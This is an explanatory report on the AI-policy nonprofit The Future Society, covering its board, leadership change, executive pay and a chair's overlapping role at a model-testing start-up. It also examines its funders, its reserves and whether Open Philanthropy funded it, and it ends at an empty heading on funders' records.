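# The Future Society: who funds it and who governs it

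## What is The Future Society, and who is responsible for it?

The Future Society (TFS) is a US-registered nonprofit that advises governments on artificial intelligence policy, mainly in Washington and Brussels and at international bodies such as the OECD. It began in 2014 as a student club at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government. Nicolas Miailhe founded it and ran it for about a decade, according to *Nicolas Miailhe*, a profile on the OECD's AI policy site. *The Future Society*, an entry in InfluenceWatch's online directory of advocacy groups, describes the early version as an incubator, citing Miailhe's LinkedIn page. TFS incorporated in Massachusetts as The Future Society, Inc. on 10 August 2016 and received its tax exemption on 1 May 2017.

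TFS describes its mission on The Future Society's *Press Room* page as "to align AI through better governance". In Idealist's *The Future Society*, a listing on a site for nonprofit jobs, TFS says the means range from laws and regulations to voluntary principles, technical standards and company policies. According to its 2024 tax return, much of which Civic Intelligence's *The Future Society Inc* reproduces, TFS held the sixth Athens Roundtable, its annual conference on AI and the rule of law, in Paris that year with more than 130 attendees. It also helped lead the public consultation for France's AI Action Summit and advised European officials on carrying out the EU's AI Act. The Future Society's *Research and Insights* includes recommendations, published in November 2026, on how governments could verify compliance with an international call for control of frontier AI models.

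### Legal form and public records

TFS is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. It pays no income tax on its charitable income, and its donors can deduct their gifts. In return, the law limits its lobbying and bars it from election campaigns.

TFS files a Form 990 every year, a mostly public return that lists a nonprofit's income, spending, board and highest salaries. Organisations with less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets may file a shorter version. TFS did so for 2016 to 2018, so the detailed record of its board starts in 2019. *Future Society Inc*, a page in ProPublica's database of nonprofit returns, covers every year from 2016 to 2024.

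Two more terms help in tracing TFS's funding. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity from which a donor recommends grants, so the charity appears as the giver instead of the donor. The EU Transparency Register is a public list where organisations that seek to influence EU institutions declare their budgets, funders and lobbyists. TFS joined it on 11 September 2018, according to *The Future Society*, a copy of its entry on LobbyFacts, a site that tracks the register.

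TFS's US and EU filings give quite different impressions of how much it lobbies. In its US tax return, TFS reported lobbying costs of $333 for 2023 and zero for 2024, when the law would have allowed it to spend $206,795. In the EU register, it declared four people, including its executive director, whose combined work on EU AI policy equals two full-time posts. The filings can both be right because the EU register covers a wider range of activities than US tax law, which counts attempts to influence specific legislation but excludes most research and most advice to officials on applying existing law.

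TFS has no office outside the United States, and its register entry gives the same Boston address for its head office and its "EU office". But it reported eleven people working abroad in 2024, nine of them in Europe, at a cost of $787,750. Most of them are probably employed through Remote and Deel, two firms that legally employ staff in countries where a client has no company of its own. TFS paid the two firms $741,614 that year. It also reported that it has a financial account in Belgium and that it controls another entity. A Belgian affiliate would fit both statements, though neither identifies one.

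### The board

A US nonprofit has no owners, and its board of directors is legally responsible for it. The directors hire the chief executive, set that person's pay and approve the budget, and they have a duty to put the organisation's interests ahead of their own. In some charities, members elect the directors. TFS reported that nobody outside its board has the power to appoint directors or approve the board's decisions, so the directors choose their own colleagues and successors. The "No" beside "Key decisions subject to board approval" in Civic Intelligence's summary refers to approval by people other than the board. Outside TFS, the tax authority and the Massachusetts attorney general can intervene.

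The returns on ProPublica give the following picture. Pay here excludes benefits.

| Year | Directors other than Miailhe | Miailhe's pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Simon Mueller, De Kai, Eileen Lach | $90,000 |
| 2020 | Mueller, De Kai, Lach, Suzanne Bays, Konstantinos Karachalios, Cyrus Hodes | $116,000 |
| 2021 | Mueller, De Kai, Lach, Bays, Caroline Galvan | $120,000 |
| 2022 | Mueller, De Kai, Galvan, Sarah Pearce, Julien Merceron | $149,600 |
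| 2023 | Mueller, De Kai, Merceron, Eva-Marie Müller-Stuler, Pearce (until October) | $150,000 |
| 2024 | Mueller, De Kai, Merceron, Müller-Stuler, Nicolas Moës | $19,000 |

Miailhe, Mueller and De Kai sat on the board in all six years, while the other members changed. The other three directors in 2021 had all left by 2023, and Karachalios and Hodes are each listed for only one year. Directors are unpaid, except for Miailhe, chief executive Moës, and Hodes, who received $30,288 in 2020.

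The returns misspell the name of Niki Iliadis, a senior member of staff, as "Niki Lliadis", and leave the accents off Moës and Müller-Stuler. They list Mueller as Simon Mueller Stansbury from 2023, and De Kai as De Kai Wu up to 2022. The 2023 return gives Yolanda Lannquist's title as "Director", but she was an employee, who worked on global AI governance until October 2024, and not a director in the legal sense.

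For 2024 TFS reported six voting board members, four of them independent. On Form 990 "independent" means, roughly, that the organisation does not pay the director as an officer or employee and has no reportable business with that person or their family. TFS did not have to name the four, but it marked six people as directors and paid only Miailhe and Moës, so the independent members must be Mueller, De Kai, Merceron and Müller-Stuler. An independent majority is desirable, but the test covers only financial ties, and Mueller and De Kai had by then served alongside the founder for at least five years.

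### From Miailhe to Moës

Miailhe was chief executive until December 2023. In March 2024 the board chose Moës, who also goes by Nick, to succeed him. Moës had been TFS's director of EU AI governance. He is an economist with a master's degree from Oxford, and before TFS he worked at Bruegel, an economic policy think tank in Brussels, according to Foresight Institute's *Nick Moës*.

Miailhe stayed on as chair. The Org's *Nicolas Miailhe*, an undated profile on a site that publishes organisation charts, describes the post as non-executive. The 2024 return is hard to reconcile with this, because it lists him as "President/Co-founder", working 40 hours a week, for $19,000, or about six and a half weeks' pay at his 2023 salary. Most likely, TFS paid him for a short handover and whoever prepared the return carried over his old title and hours, but nothing in the return confirms this.

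TFS now lists Miailhe as a former chair. The tax returns and both men's public profiles don't give the date he left or name a successor. TFS marks departures during the year on its returns, as it did for Pearce in 2023 and Lannquist in 2024, but there is no such mark beside Miailhe's name, so he probably still held his seat at the end of 2024 and gave it up later.

The senior staff have also changed. OECD's *Yohann Ralle* lists Ralle, a former deputy national coordinator for AI in the French government, as director of European AI governance. Emily Gillett held that post in 2024.

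### Pay

TFS paid Miailhe $150,000 in 2023, plus $16,320 in other compensation. In 2024 it paid his successor, Moës, $163,600, plus $6,830 in other compensation. Total compensation for the top job therefore rose by about 2%. Moës's own pay rose much more, from $99,407 in 2023.

Miailhe's salary grew by two thirds between 2019 and 2023, while TFS's income grew more than fourfold. *The Future Society Inc*, a page on Lucido Data's nonprofit finance comparison site, puts the highest pay package at 9% of total expenses in 2024, the same as the median for 3,895 US nonprofits in international affairs. Four other employees earned between $105,000 and $128,000 that year, a fairly flat pay scale.

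The board reviews and approves the president's pay. TFS also reported on the form that independent people approve the chief executive's pay using data on comparable posts, and record how they decided.

### Internal policies

In its 2024 return, TFS reported that it has a written conflict-of-interest policy and regularly monitors and enforces compliance. Each year the president sends a form to every director, officer and employee, who must sign it and disclose any financial interests and family relationships that could create a conflict. TFS also reported that it keeps minutes of board and committee meetings.

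An independent accountant audits TFS's accounts, and a committee reviews and approves them. Civic Intelligence shows "No" beside "Audited financial statements prepared" because it mislabels the answer to a question about consolidated accounts, which groups of organisations produce. The fields for an ordinary audit both read "yes". TFS filed its previous return before the auditors had finished and later had to adjust some opening balances for 2024, although total assets and liabilities did not change.

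*Future Society Inc*, a page on Charity Navigator, which rates US charities, likewise lists TFS as having an audit committee and a policy on keeping records, and shows no loans to or from its officers. Nonprofits that file Form 990 also state whether they have a whistleblower policy, which protects staff who report wrongdoing. Neither site's checklist includes TFS's answer, so it is unconfirmed here whether TFS has one.

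### Two overlapping roles

While he chaired TFS, Miailhe was also co-founder and chief executive of PRISM Eval, a Paris start-up that tests advanced AI models. It specialises in interpretability (studying what goes on inside a model) and red teaming (attacking a model to find out how it fails).

The difficulty is that TFS advises on rules that could bring more business to a company that sells model testing. Chapter V of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models and requires developers of the most powerful ones to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. In 2024 TFS recommended ways to turn the chapter's requirements into concrete commitments, and it twice discussed the Act's implementation with a member of the cabinet of Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice-president of the European Commission.

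None of this is evidence that Miailhe shaped TFS's advice to serve his company's interests. By 2023, when he still ran TFS, it had already begun to focus on the risks of advanced AI and the safeguards needed. TFS would probably support stricter testing whether or not its chair had a business in the field, so its policy positions don't show whether his company's interests influenced them.

TFS had real safeguards. Four of the six directors were independent, and Miailhe no longer ran the organization day to day. TFS also reported no business dealings in 2024, above the form's thresholds, with any of its officers or directors or with any company in which they held more than 35%. That rules out large direct payments to Miailhe. It would rule out payments to PRISM Eval only if his stake in the company were above 35%, and the return does not give the size of his stake.

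TFS's account of its conflict policy is weak on what happens after someone discloses an interest. The return includes a question about how organisations deal with conflicts, including any bar on taking part in the decision. TFS described only its annual disclosure form and did not mention recusal. It named the president as the person who collected the disclosures, and Miailhe still held that title on the return. TFS may well have asked him to step out of discussions about model testing, but it did not say so in the return. His departure from the chair has since ended this particular overlap.

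Moës's double role is a smaller matter. *Nick Moës*, a profile from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, lists him as executive director and secretary of the board. A secretary normally keeps the minutes and corporate records, so Moës is in charge of the record of the board's review of his own work. Mueller, an unpaid director, was both clerk, as Massachusetts calls the secretary, and treasurer through 2022. From 2023 the returns list him only as treasurer.

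Heads of small American charities fairly often serve as secretary too, and a board can manage the problem by meeting without the chief executive to discuss performance or pay. TFS's answers on how it sets pay suggest that its board does this, though the form has no question about closed sessions. Moës may also have given up the post. The IAPP profile still lists him on two standards committees, but the Foresight Institute says his membership of both ended in 2024, so the profile's text is probably about two years old.

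## Where has its money come from?

TFS earned much of its early income by selling advice. Its income now comes almost entirely from gifts and grants. In 2023, the best-documented year, nearly all of that money came from five sources. The yearly figures below are from ProPublica. Net assets are what TFS owns minus what it owes, which is roughly its reserves.

| Year | Revenue | Share from contributions | Expenses | Net assets |
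|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $20,100 | 100% | $0 | $20,100 |
| 2017 | $53,827 | 100% | $44,582 | $29,345 |
| 2018 | $167,015 | 57.7% | $231,749 | $30,427 |
| 2019 | $469,326 | 33.3% | $511,683 | −$11,929 |
| 2020 | $951,298 | 94.1% | $838,001 | $133,444 |
| 2021 | $755,388 | 84.2% | $725,188 | $156,416 |
| 2022 | $2,090,712 | 89.4% | $1,075,832 | $1,171,296 |
| 2023 | $2,173,381 | 96.9% | $1,193,671 | $2,151,982 |
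| 2024 | $3,406,697 | 95.8% | $1,927,009 | $3,630,507 |

ProPublica had no 2025 return for TFS as of May 2026. That is normal, since the tax authority received TFS's recent returns in October or November of the following year, according to *The Future Society*, a page in Cause IQ's commercial directory of US nonprofits.

The figures for 2018 don't add up. TFS began that year with net assets of $29,345 and lost $64,734, which should have left it about $35,000 below zero, but it reported ending the year with $30,427. InfluenceWatch also gives two revenue figures for 2020, $996,245 in its text and $951,298 in its table. Cause IQ lists two returns for that year, so TFS probably amended the first. Neither discrepancy changes the overall trend.

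### From fees to donations

In 2019 TFS earned $313,199 from services, two thirds of its $469,326 in revenue. In 2024 its revenue was $3,406,697, of which 95.8% came from contributions and 1.2% ($40,000) from services.

Most of the change happened between 2019 and 2020, when contributions rose from $156,127 to $895,038 and service income fell to $56,260. Service income recovered to $201,124 in 2022 before dropping again. Overall, TFS sold less advisory work as donations grew. In 2024 its investments brought in $102,819, more than twice what its clients paid.

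The available evidence doesn't establish who TFS's paying clients were. Form 990 doesn't require a nonprofit to name its customers, and the other evidence is indirect. EY's *The Future Society*, an undated profile on the accounting firm's website, lists consulting services among TFS's activities. InfluenceWatch reports that TFS advised Rwanda on its AI strategy, and that in 2022 it helped Ghana and Tunisia develop AI policies, ethical guidelines and plans to implement them. The work for Ghana and Tunisia coincides with the 2022 recovery in service income, but InfluenceWatch doesn't identify who paid for it, and development agencies often pay for this kind of advice on a government's behalf. UNESCO and the Open Society Foundations, which launched an online course on AI and the courts with TFS in 2022, could also have paid for work.

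The move away from fees has made TFS less dependent on the governments it advises and much more dependent on donors.

### How long the reserves would last

TFS spent $1,927,009 in 2024 and ended the year with net assets of $3,630,507, equal to about 23 months of spending at that rate. At the end of 2019, its liabilities exceeded its assets.

TFS built up almost all of this reserve from 2022 to 2024, when it took in $7.67 million and spent $4.20 million. It left 45% of its income unspent, which is a lot for a charity of its size.

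The 23 months may overstate how much TFS can freely use. Under US accounting rules, a charity counts an unconditional grant as revenue when the donor promises it, even if it is meant to last several years. If a donor promised $900,000 in 2024 for three years of work, TFS would record the whole amount as 2024 revenue. The $600,000 intended for 2025 and 2026 would still be in its net assets at the end of 2024, though some of it might not have arrived. Donors can also restrict money to a particular project. ProPublica's summary gives only total net assets, so it doesn't show how much is restricted.

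The $102,819 of investment income suggests that much of the money was held in cash. Safe dollar deposits paid roughly 5% in 2024, so earning that much would take about $2 million. The cash may still have carried restrictions.

TFS's expenses rose by 61% in 2024. If they rose as fast again in 2025, the same reserves would cover a shorter period, about 14 months.

### The five funders of 2023

TFS's entry in the EU Transparency Register for 2023 is the best single record of its donors. According to LobbyFacts, TFS declared a budget of €1,990,992 and five major contributions.

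| Funder | Amount | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| DALHAP Investments Limited | €750,000 | 37.7% |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | €377,000 | 18.9% |
| Future of Life Institute | €365,000 | 18.3% |
| Laidir Foundation | €274,000 | 13.8% |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | €155,000 | 7.8% |
| All five | €1,921,000 | 96.5% |

The "budget" of €1,990,992 in the September 2024 entry means income. It matches TFS's US revenue of $2,173,381 at about $1.09 to the euro, a normal rate for 2023, whereas TFS spent only $1.19 million. The funders TFS declared for 2024 and 2025 have not been confirmed for this report.

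DALHAP was the largest of the five, and the one about which least is known. Its owner and its reason for giving could not be established. "Limited" shows only that it is a limited company, a form common in Britain, Ireland and many former British territories. It could be a wealthy individual's vehicle for giving, or a business with investments of its own, possibly in AI. US foundations list their grants in their tax returns, so a recipient's account can be checked against the donor's. A foreign company files no such return, so TFS's declaration is the only source for the €750,000.

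The Silicon Valley Community Foundation is a California charity that hosts donor-advised funds, so one of its account holders may have made the decision to support TFS. Records of its grants to TFS are hard to reconcile. Cause IQ lists an undated grant of $1,000,000 labelled "International Development", which is too broad to show what the donor wanted. Kindora's *Future Society Inc*, a fundraising-site page based on US tax returns, lists two grants totalling $1.8 million. If those include the $1,000,000, the other was about $800,000, and neither matches the €377,000 (about $412,000) that TFS declared for 2023. TFS may have spread a grant over several years, or the directories may have missed one. Cause IQ added the $1,000,000 grant in May 2024, so it could well date from 2022. That would explain most of the rise in contributions that year, from $636,227 to $1,869,538.

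The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. It awarded its grant through a funding round run by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises panels of evaluators to advise large donors. The fund lists the grant as general support, meaning it was not for a specific project. Even so, FLI's interest in TFS is clear. FLI's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) describes years of policy work on the EU's AI Act, on which TFS was also advising officials in 2023.

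The fund recommended $365,000, but TFS declared €365,000. TFS most likely entered the dollar figure without converting it. If so, the true amount was about €334,000 and the five funders' combined share was closer to 95%.

The Laidir Foundation's grant is the easiest to check. Cause IQ lists it at $300,000 (about €275,000), with the purpose "Improve AI Governance".

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, named after the founder of the technology publisher IDG, funds uses of AI and data for the public good. It had already given TFS $250,000 in 2022, according to InfluenceWatch, which cites the foundation's grants database. That was 12% of TFS's revenue for the year. This report does not confirm what the two grants were for.

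### Sponsors of the Athens Roundtable

In the same register entry, TFS wrote that foundations, law firms, companies, intergovernmental organisations and other nonprofits often sponsor the Athens Roundtable. Each sponsorship package was worth about 1% of its budget, and together the packages made up 10 to 12.5% of yearly revenue.

This is hard to reconcile with the list of five funders. The sponsors' share for 2023 would be between €199,000 and €249,000, but the five named funders leave only about €70,000 for all other sources. TFS also reported $65,000 (about €60,000) of service revenue that year. If none of that was sponsorship, sponsors could have given only about €10,000.

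Currency errors could explain part of the gap. If TFS also entered DALHAP's contribution in dollars, as it seems to have done with FLI's, the five would account for about 92% of revenue, leaving 8%, but there is no direct evidence of this second error. Some of the five may also have sponsored the event, and TFS may have included their sponsorship packages in the totals it declared for them. Or sponsors may have paid for the venue or catering directly, so the money never appeared in TFS's revenue. The simplest explanation is that the sentence gives a rough figure for a typical year and 2023 was not typical.

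TFS did not name the sponsors in the entry. A sponsorship package worth 1% of the 2023 budget would have cost about €20,000, a modest sum for a company that wants to be seen at a policy conference. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and GitHub all sent people to that year's event in Washington, according to the programme description on Cause IQ, but their attendance doesn't show that they sponsored it. TFS held the 2025 edition in London in partnership with the OECD and UNESCO, according to its *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026). A partner may contribute money, or only its name and staff time.

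### Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The longest public record of support for TFS comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has spent heavily on reducing the risks of advanced AI. The fund has recommended these amounts for TFS:

| Round | Donor | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, first half | Jaan Tallinn | $130,000 |
| 2020, first half | Jed McCaleb | $30,000 |
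| 2020, second half | The fund's donor-advised fund | $37,000 |
| 2022, second half | Jaan Tallinn | $84,000 |
| 2023, second half | Future of Life Institute | $365,000 |
| 2023, second half | Jaan Tallinn | $11,000 |
| 2024 | Jaan Tallinn | $97,000 |
| 2025 | Jaan Tallinn | $336,000 |
| 2026 | Jaan Tallinn | $42,000, plus up to $150,000 in matching funds |
| 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz | $277,000 |

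Tallinn's share is $700,000 before any matching funds. McCaleb is a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and is a main funder of Open Philanthropy, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund names him personally as the source of the $277,000. The three recommendations from 2020 total $197,000, more than a fifth of TFS's revenue in the year it switched from fees to donations.

The fund sets grant amounts in an unusual way. Each evaluator estimates how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant, and the donor similarly decides how much to trust each evaluator. Software then simulates many ways of dividing the money. In 2025 Tallinn could also adjust the final amounts himself.

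The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* confirms the $336,000 for TFS, again as general support. That was about 1% of the $34.33 million recommended in the round. Twelve evaluators worked in three tracks (Main, Fairness and Freedom), and the whole amount for TFS came from the Freedom Track. Its three members were Nell Watson, Zvi Mowshowitz and one person who chose to stay anonymous. An early award of $10,000 had made TFS's application eligible in all three tracks, but the other two recommended nothing for it, though their nine evaluators may just have preferred other applicants. The $336,000 was equal to 17% of TFS's 2024 spending, and it depended on the judgement of three evaluators and the donor who trusted them.

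These are recommendations, and the fund warns that some may never become grants if they prove too hard to arrange. TFS declared FLI's money for 2023, which is good evidence that it was paid. Tallinn probably paid the $336,000 as well, but there is no confirmation that TFS received it.

### Smaller and older grants

Kindora lists several other funders, none of them with dates:

- Vanguard Charitable, $126,000
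- Founders Pledge, $47,000
- Fathom, $20,000
- Jain Family Institute, $10,000

Its page gives a total of $4.5 million from five funders, but the table on that page lists about $2.2 million from six, including FLI and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The page also puts FLI's total at $155,000, less than half the $365,000 recommended in 2023. It may be missing some returns, or FLI may have paid in instalments.

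Vanguard Charitable also hosts donor-advised funds, so the actual donor is again hidden. Founders Pledge is a charity that helps entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth. Its *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants for testing AI models and coordinating policy groups, none to TFS. It covers only six months, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the $47,000.

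For 2021, TFS declared €101,592 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and €74,075 from the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy of the mining billionaire Andrew Forrest and Nicola Forrest. InfluenceWatch took both figures from the EU register, where TFS reported them itself. This report has no confirmation from Minderoo. InfluenceWatch also mentions a Mozilla Foundation grant but gives no amount. The smallest gift on record is $625 from the Issroff Family Foundation, which Cause IQ lists under education.

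### How dependent is TFS on a few donors?

In 2023 TFS relied on DALHAP for more than a third of its income, and on its three largest funders for three quarters. These funders may also be less separate than they look, since Tallinn co-founded FLI and has given it money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation's money, though, could have come from more than one donor.

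Losing a large donor would have hurt TFS less than those shares suggest, because it spent much less than it raised. Without DALHAP's contribution, its 2023 revenue would have been about $1.35 million, still more than its expenses of $1.19 million. If it had also lost the Silicon Valley Community Foundation's money, it would have run a deficit of about $250,000. Its reserves could have covered deficits of that size for several years.

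The position has probably become less comfortable since then. TFS spent $1.93 million in 2024, so it needs much more money each year to maintain its current level of activity. It is also unclear who supplied most of that year's $3.26 million in contributions. Only Tallinn's recommended $97,000, about 3% of the total, can be tied to 2024 with any confidence.

The matching funds in the 2026 round are meant to help with this problem. The Survival and Flourishing Fund introduced matching pledges in 2025, partly to make the groups it supports more independent and to bring in other donors. TFS can collect the $150,000 only by raising money elsewhere. The fund's example matching rates are half, equal and triple, so TFS might need between $50,000 and $300,000 in outside donations to claim the full amount.

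## Has Open Philanthropy funded The Future Society?

There is no known published grant from Open Philanthropy to TFS. It may still have made one, because its public records are incomplete and some of its support may reach recipients under other names. The closest known link is a 2026 recommendation that TFS receive $277,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, one of Open Philanthropy's two main funders.

Open Philanthropy is a US organisation that finds and recommends grants, mostly for Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has funded work on AI safety since 2015. On 18 November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving to signal its growing work with other donors. For most of its history it had worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", the couple's foundation, according to *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

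### How its AI grants work

Open Philanthropy's staff investigate and recommend grants, and a separate entity usually pays them. Good Ventures is among the most common payers. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* explains that Good Ventures has no employees of its own and relies on Open Philanthropy's research. Other payers are donor-advised funds, a public charity called Open Philanthropy Advisors, and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, whose tax status allows more lobbying than a charity's. Most of the money comes from Tuna and Moskovitz.

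Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance describes how to apply for funding. Applicants first sent an expression of interest, meant to take no more than an hour. Those who passed wrote a full proposal, another two to six hours of work. If that also succeeded, a staff member opened an investigation and agreed on the plan and budget with the applicant. Payment depended on legal checks.

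Open Philanthropy typically preferred first grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. It set a higher bar for general support than for a specific project. In October 2024 it raised the bar for all applicants because it had received more strong applications than its staff could handle. TFS's work on international AI governance would have fitted the call, but it is unknown whether TFS applied.

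After an award, Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures usually publishes a short notice naming the recipient, amount and purpose. The notices typically begin "Open Philanthropy recommended a grant", so they record Open Philanthropy's recommendation even when another entity pays.

### What the records show

Web searches under the old and new names find no such notice for TFS. They could have missed one, because they did not cover every entry in the Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures grants databases, or TFS's own website. Other records help narrow the period in which a grant could have gone unnoticed.

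The evidence against such funding is strongest for the years up to 2020. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists all 37 grants it had made since 2015 that were at least partly meant to improve AI governance. TFS is not among the recipients, which include the Wilson Center, the World Economic Forum and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The list runs into 2020, the year donations replaced fees as TFS's main income.

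TFS's EU declaration makes a large direct grant in 2023 unlikely. It lists five funders, and neither Open Philanthropy nor Good Ventures is among them. Even allowing for possible currency errors in the declaration, TFS's other sources together supplied at most about 8% of its income, or $175,000, which is less than Open Philanthropy's usual minimum for a first grant.

Less is known about TFS's donors in 2022 and from 2024 onward, so a direct grant in those years would be easier to miss. A list of Open Philanthropy's 25 newest grants, from shortly before it changed its name, includes three in its programme on risks from advanced AI, none of them to TFS. But 25 grants are a small sample of its work.

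Newer grants are harder to check. Since November 2025, each of Coefficient Giving's funds has shown its own "featured grants", and there is no longer a central database. The featured lists may leave grants out, so TFS's absence from one would be weak evidence that it received no grant.

### Grants for similar work

Open Philanthropy has published grants to several organisations that do work close to TFS's:

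| Recipient | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $2,800,000 | June 2025 | General support |
| Talos Network | $1,493,840 in two grants | After July 2024 | General support |
| Tony Blair Institute for Global Change | $636,000 over two years | November 2024 | AI governance initiatives |

The largest grant was for research and for training people who want to enter the field, according to Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)*. It equals 82% of TFS's 2024 revenue. The Talos Network prepares people for careers in European AI policy, according to Good Ventures' notice of those two grants.

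The Tony Blair Institute's project is the most similar to TFS's work. Good Ventures' *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change — AI Governance Initiatives* describes plans for policy papers, roundtables and briefings. The grant comes to $318,000 a year, slightly less than the $336,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for TFS in 2025.

Open Philanthropy also publishes much smaller grants, such as one of $35,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university researchers, for work at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The notice names both the recipient charity and the project, so a search for TFS's name might still find a grant made to TFS through a similar intermediary.

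Good Ventures' listings can also include grants that came through the call for proposals, such as $500,000 for Speculative Technologies, which used it for a 15-week leadership programme on AI safety.

Open Philanthropy would therefore probably have published a notice of any ordinary-sized grant to TFS. The probability is hard to judge because published examples don't show how many grants Open Philanthropy leaves unpublished.

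### Support through other donors

The call for proposals said that strong applications might receive money from Good Ventures or any of more than 20 other philanthropists. Applicants could choose whether to let Open Philanthropy share their materials with these donors.

In a footnote to the call, Open Philanthropy estimated that the other donors would together give more than $50 million to the field in 2024. It estimated that all philanthropy aimed at catastrophic risks from AI came to less than $200 million a year, so the other donors' share was probably at least a quarter. Each gave far less than Open Philanthropy did, and together they turned down most of its recommendations. They also usually had other advisers.

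If a donor advised by Open Philanthropy had paid for a grant to TFS, TFS's records would show the donor or the donor's fund. Listing Open Philanthropy as the funder would be misleading, because it would have provided only advice.

In an essay on its change of name, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, across all its causes. By November 2025, the total for 2025 was already more than twice that. The call for AI governance proposals closed on 25 January 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, and staff now spend more of their time looking for gaps to fill themselves.

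### Support through regranting bodies

Some organisations receive money from large donors and regrant it in smaller amounts. A recipient's accounts then normally show only the organisation that made the final payment. Coefficient Giving has funded this kind of regranting, though the examples in its essay, such as Blueprint Biosecurity, are in other fields. It also gave early support to Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on AI among other causes, but that money was for Longview's running costs, not for regranting.

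In its call, Open Philanthropy named five other funders interested in some of the same topics: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Founders Pledge, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Longview. Of these, only the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Founders Pledge have a recorded link to TFS, and there is no evidence that Open Philanthropy's money paid for their grants.

The Long-Term Future Fund is now closing. It has made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The grants averaged about $43,000, so a typical one would have made little difference to TFS's recent budgets.

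Open Philanthropy gave FLI a grant in each year from 2015 to 2018, according to the list of early AI governance grants. FLI's grant to TFS came in 2023, five years after the last of these, and no document connects it to them.

### Dustin Moskovitz's $277,000

The Survival and Flourishing Fund names "Jaan Tallinn & Dustin Moskovitz" as the sources of its 2026 grant to TFS. It lists the amounts as $42,000 and a $150,000 matching pledge, followed by "and $277,000". The amounts appear to follow the order of the names, so the $277,000 would be Moskovitz's. Other organisations' entries support this reading, because those that name only Tallinn have no second amount after an "and".

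Moskovitz's part is larger than Tallinn's grant and matching pledge combined, and equals about 14% of what TFS spent in 2024.

This money is from one of Open Philanthropy's main funders, but the listing does not show that it is an Open Philanthropy grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses independent assessors, and its entry for TFS does not mention Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz may have consulted Coefficient Giving's staff or arranged to pay through Good Ventures, but there is no evidence of either.

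It is also a recommendation, and there is no confirmation yet that TFS has received the money. If Moskovitz pays, it will be fair to call him a funder of TFS, but calling Open Philanthropy one would need further evidence.

### Who was behind the Silicon Valley Community Foundation's grants?

The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which provided about a fifth of TFS's declared income in 2023, is the main ambiguous case because both Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have had donor-advised funds there.

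Open Philanthropy's link to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation dates from 2017, according to *Open Philanthropy Project and Silicon Valley Community Foundation have/had a hierarchical relationship*, an entry in LittleSis, a database of ties between powerful people and organisations. The entry reproduces an old statement in which Open Philanthropy said it typically recommended grants to its own fund at the foundation. Most of the money in that fund came from Tuna and Moskovitz. *Open Philanthropy Project*, Inside Philanthropy's profile for grant seekers, also describes the arrangement. Open Philanthropy's later governance page mentions donor-advised funds but doesn't name the charity that hosts them, so it is unclear whether the fund was still in use in 2023.

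The Survival and Flourishing Fund still has an account there under its own name. It sometimes uses donor-advised funds at other charities as well.

Stanford's *Donor Advised Funds (DAFs)* explains that the host charity has the final say on grants from these accounts, so TFS was right to name the foundation as its funder. But the name doesn't identify the person or organisation that asked the foundation to make the grant.

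There are many other candidates. The foundation's donors gave out nearly $4.6 billion in 2023, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Where Tech, Politics and Giving Meet* (2024). The €377,000 that TFS declared for that year was less than one ten-thousandth of the total.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund probably did not recommend most of the money. Its published recommendations for TFS from 2020 to 2025 total $725,000, excluding FLI's grant, which TFS declared separately. One directory lists $1.8 million from the foundation. If that total is right, more than $1 million came from another account or from recommendations the fund did not publish, even if every published recommendation went through the foundation.

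Open Philanthropy did not necessarily supply the rest. Any of the foundation's other account holders could have done so, and Open Philanthropy would normally have published a notice of a grant it recommended, whichever entity paid. A grant letter naming the account, or a statement from TFS or the donor, would settle the matter. Without one of these, the money can't fairly be attributed to either organisation.

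## How much does it disclose about its funders?

TFS appears to disclose little more about its funders than the law requires. Its tax returns show how much it receives, and its EU register entry names its largest donors. TFS is not known to publish a full list of its funders and what each one gave.

### US tax returns

Charities list the name, address and gift of each large donor on Schedule B, an attachment to Form 990. The threshold is usually $5,000 a year, but charities with broad public support may use a higher one of 2% of total contributions, which would have been about $65,000 for TFS in 2024. The tax authority receives the names, but a charity can remove them from the public copy. ProPublica therefore shows that TFS received $3,263,719 in contributions in 2024, but doesn't name any of the donors.

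This secrecy is deliberate. Donors may want to avoid harassment or many other requests for money. In 2021 the US Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to send their Schedule B to the state's attorney general, even though the state was supposed to keep it confidential.

The law protects donors' names more than the amounts they gave. Anyone can ask a charity for its last three returns, and the copies must normally show the amount of each large gift, unless the amount would identify the donor. Schedule B of TFS's 2024 return could therefore show whether most of that year's money came from a few donors or many.

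### Funders' own records

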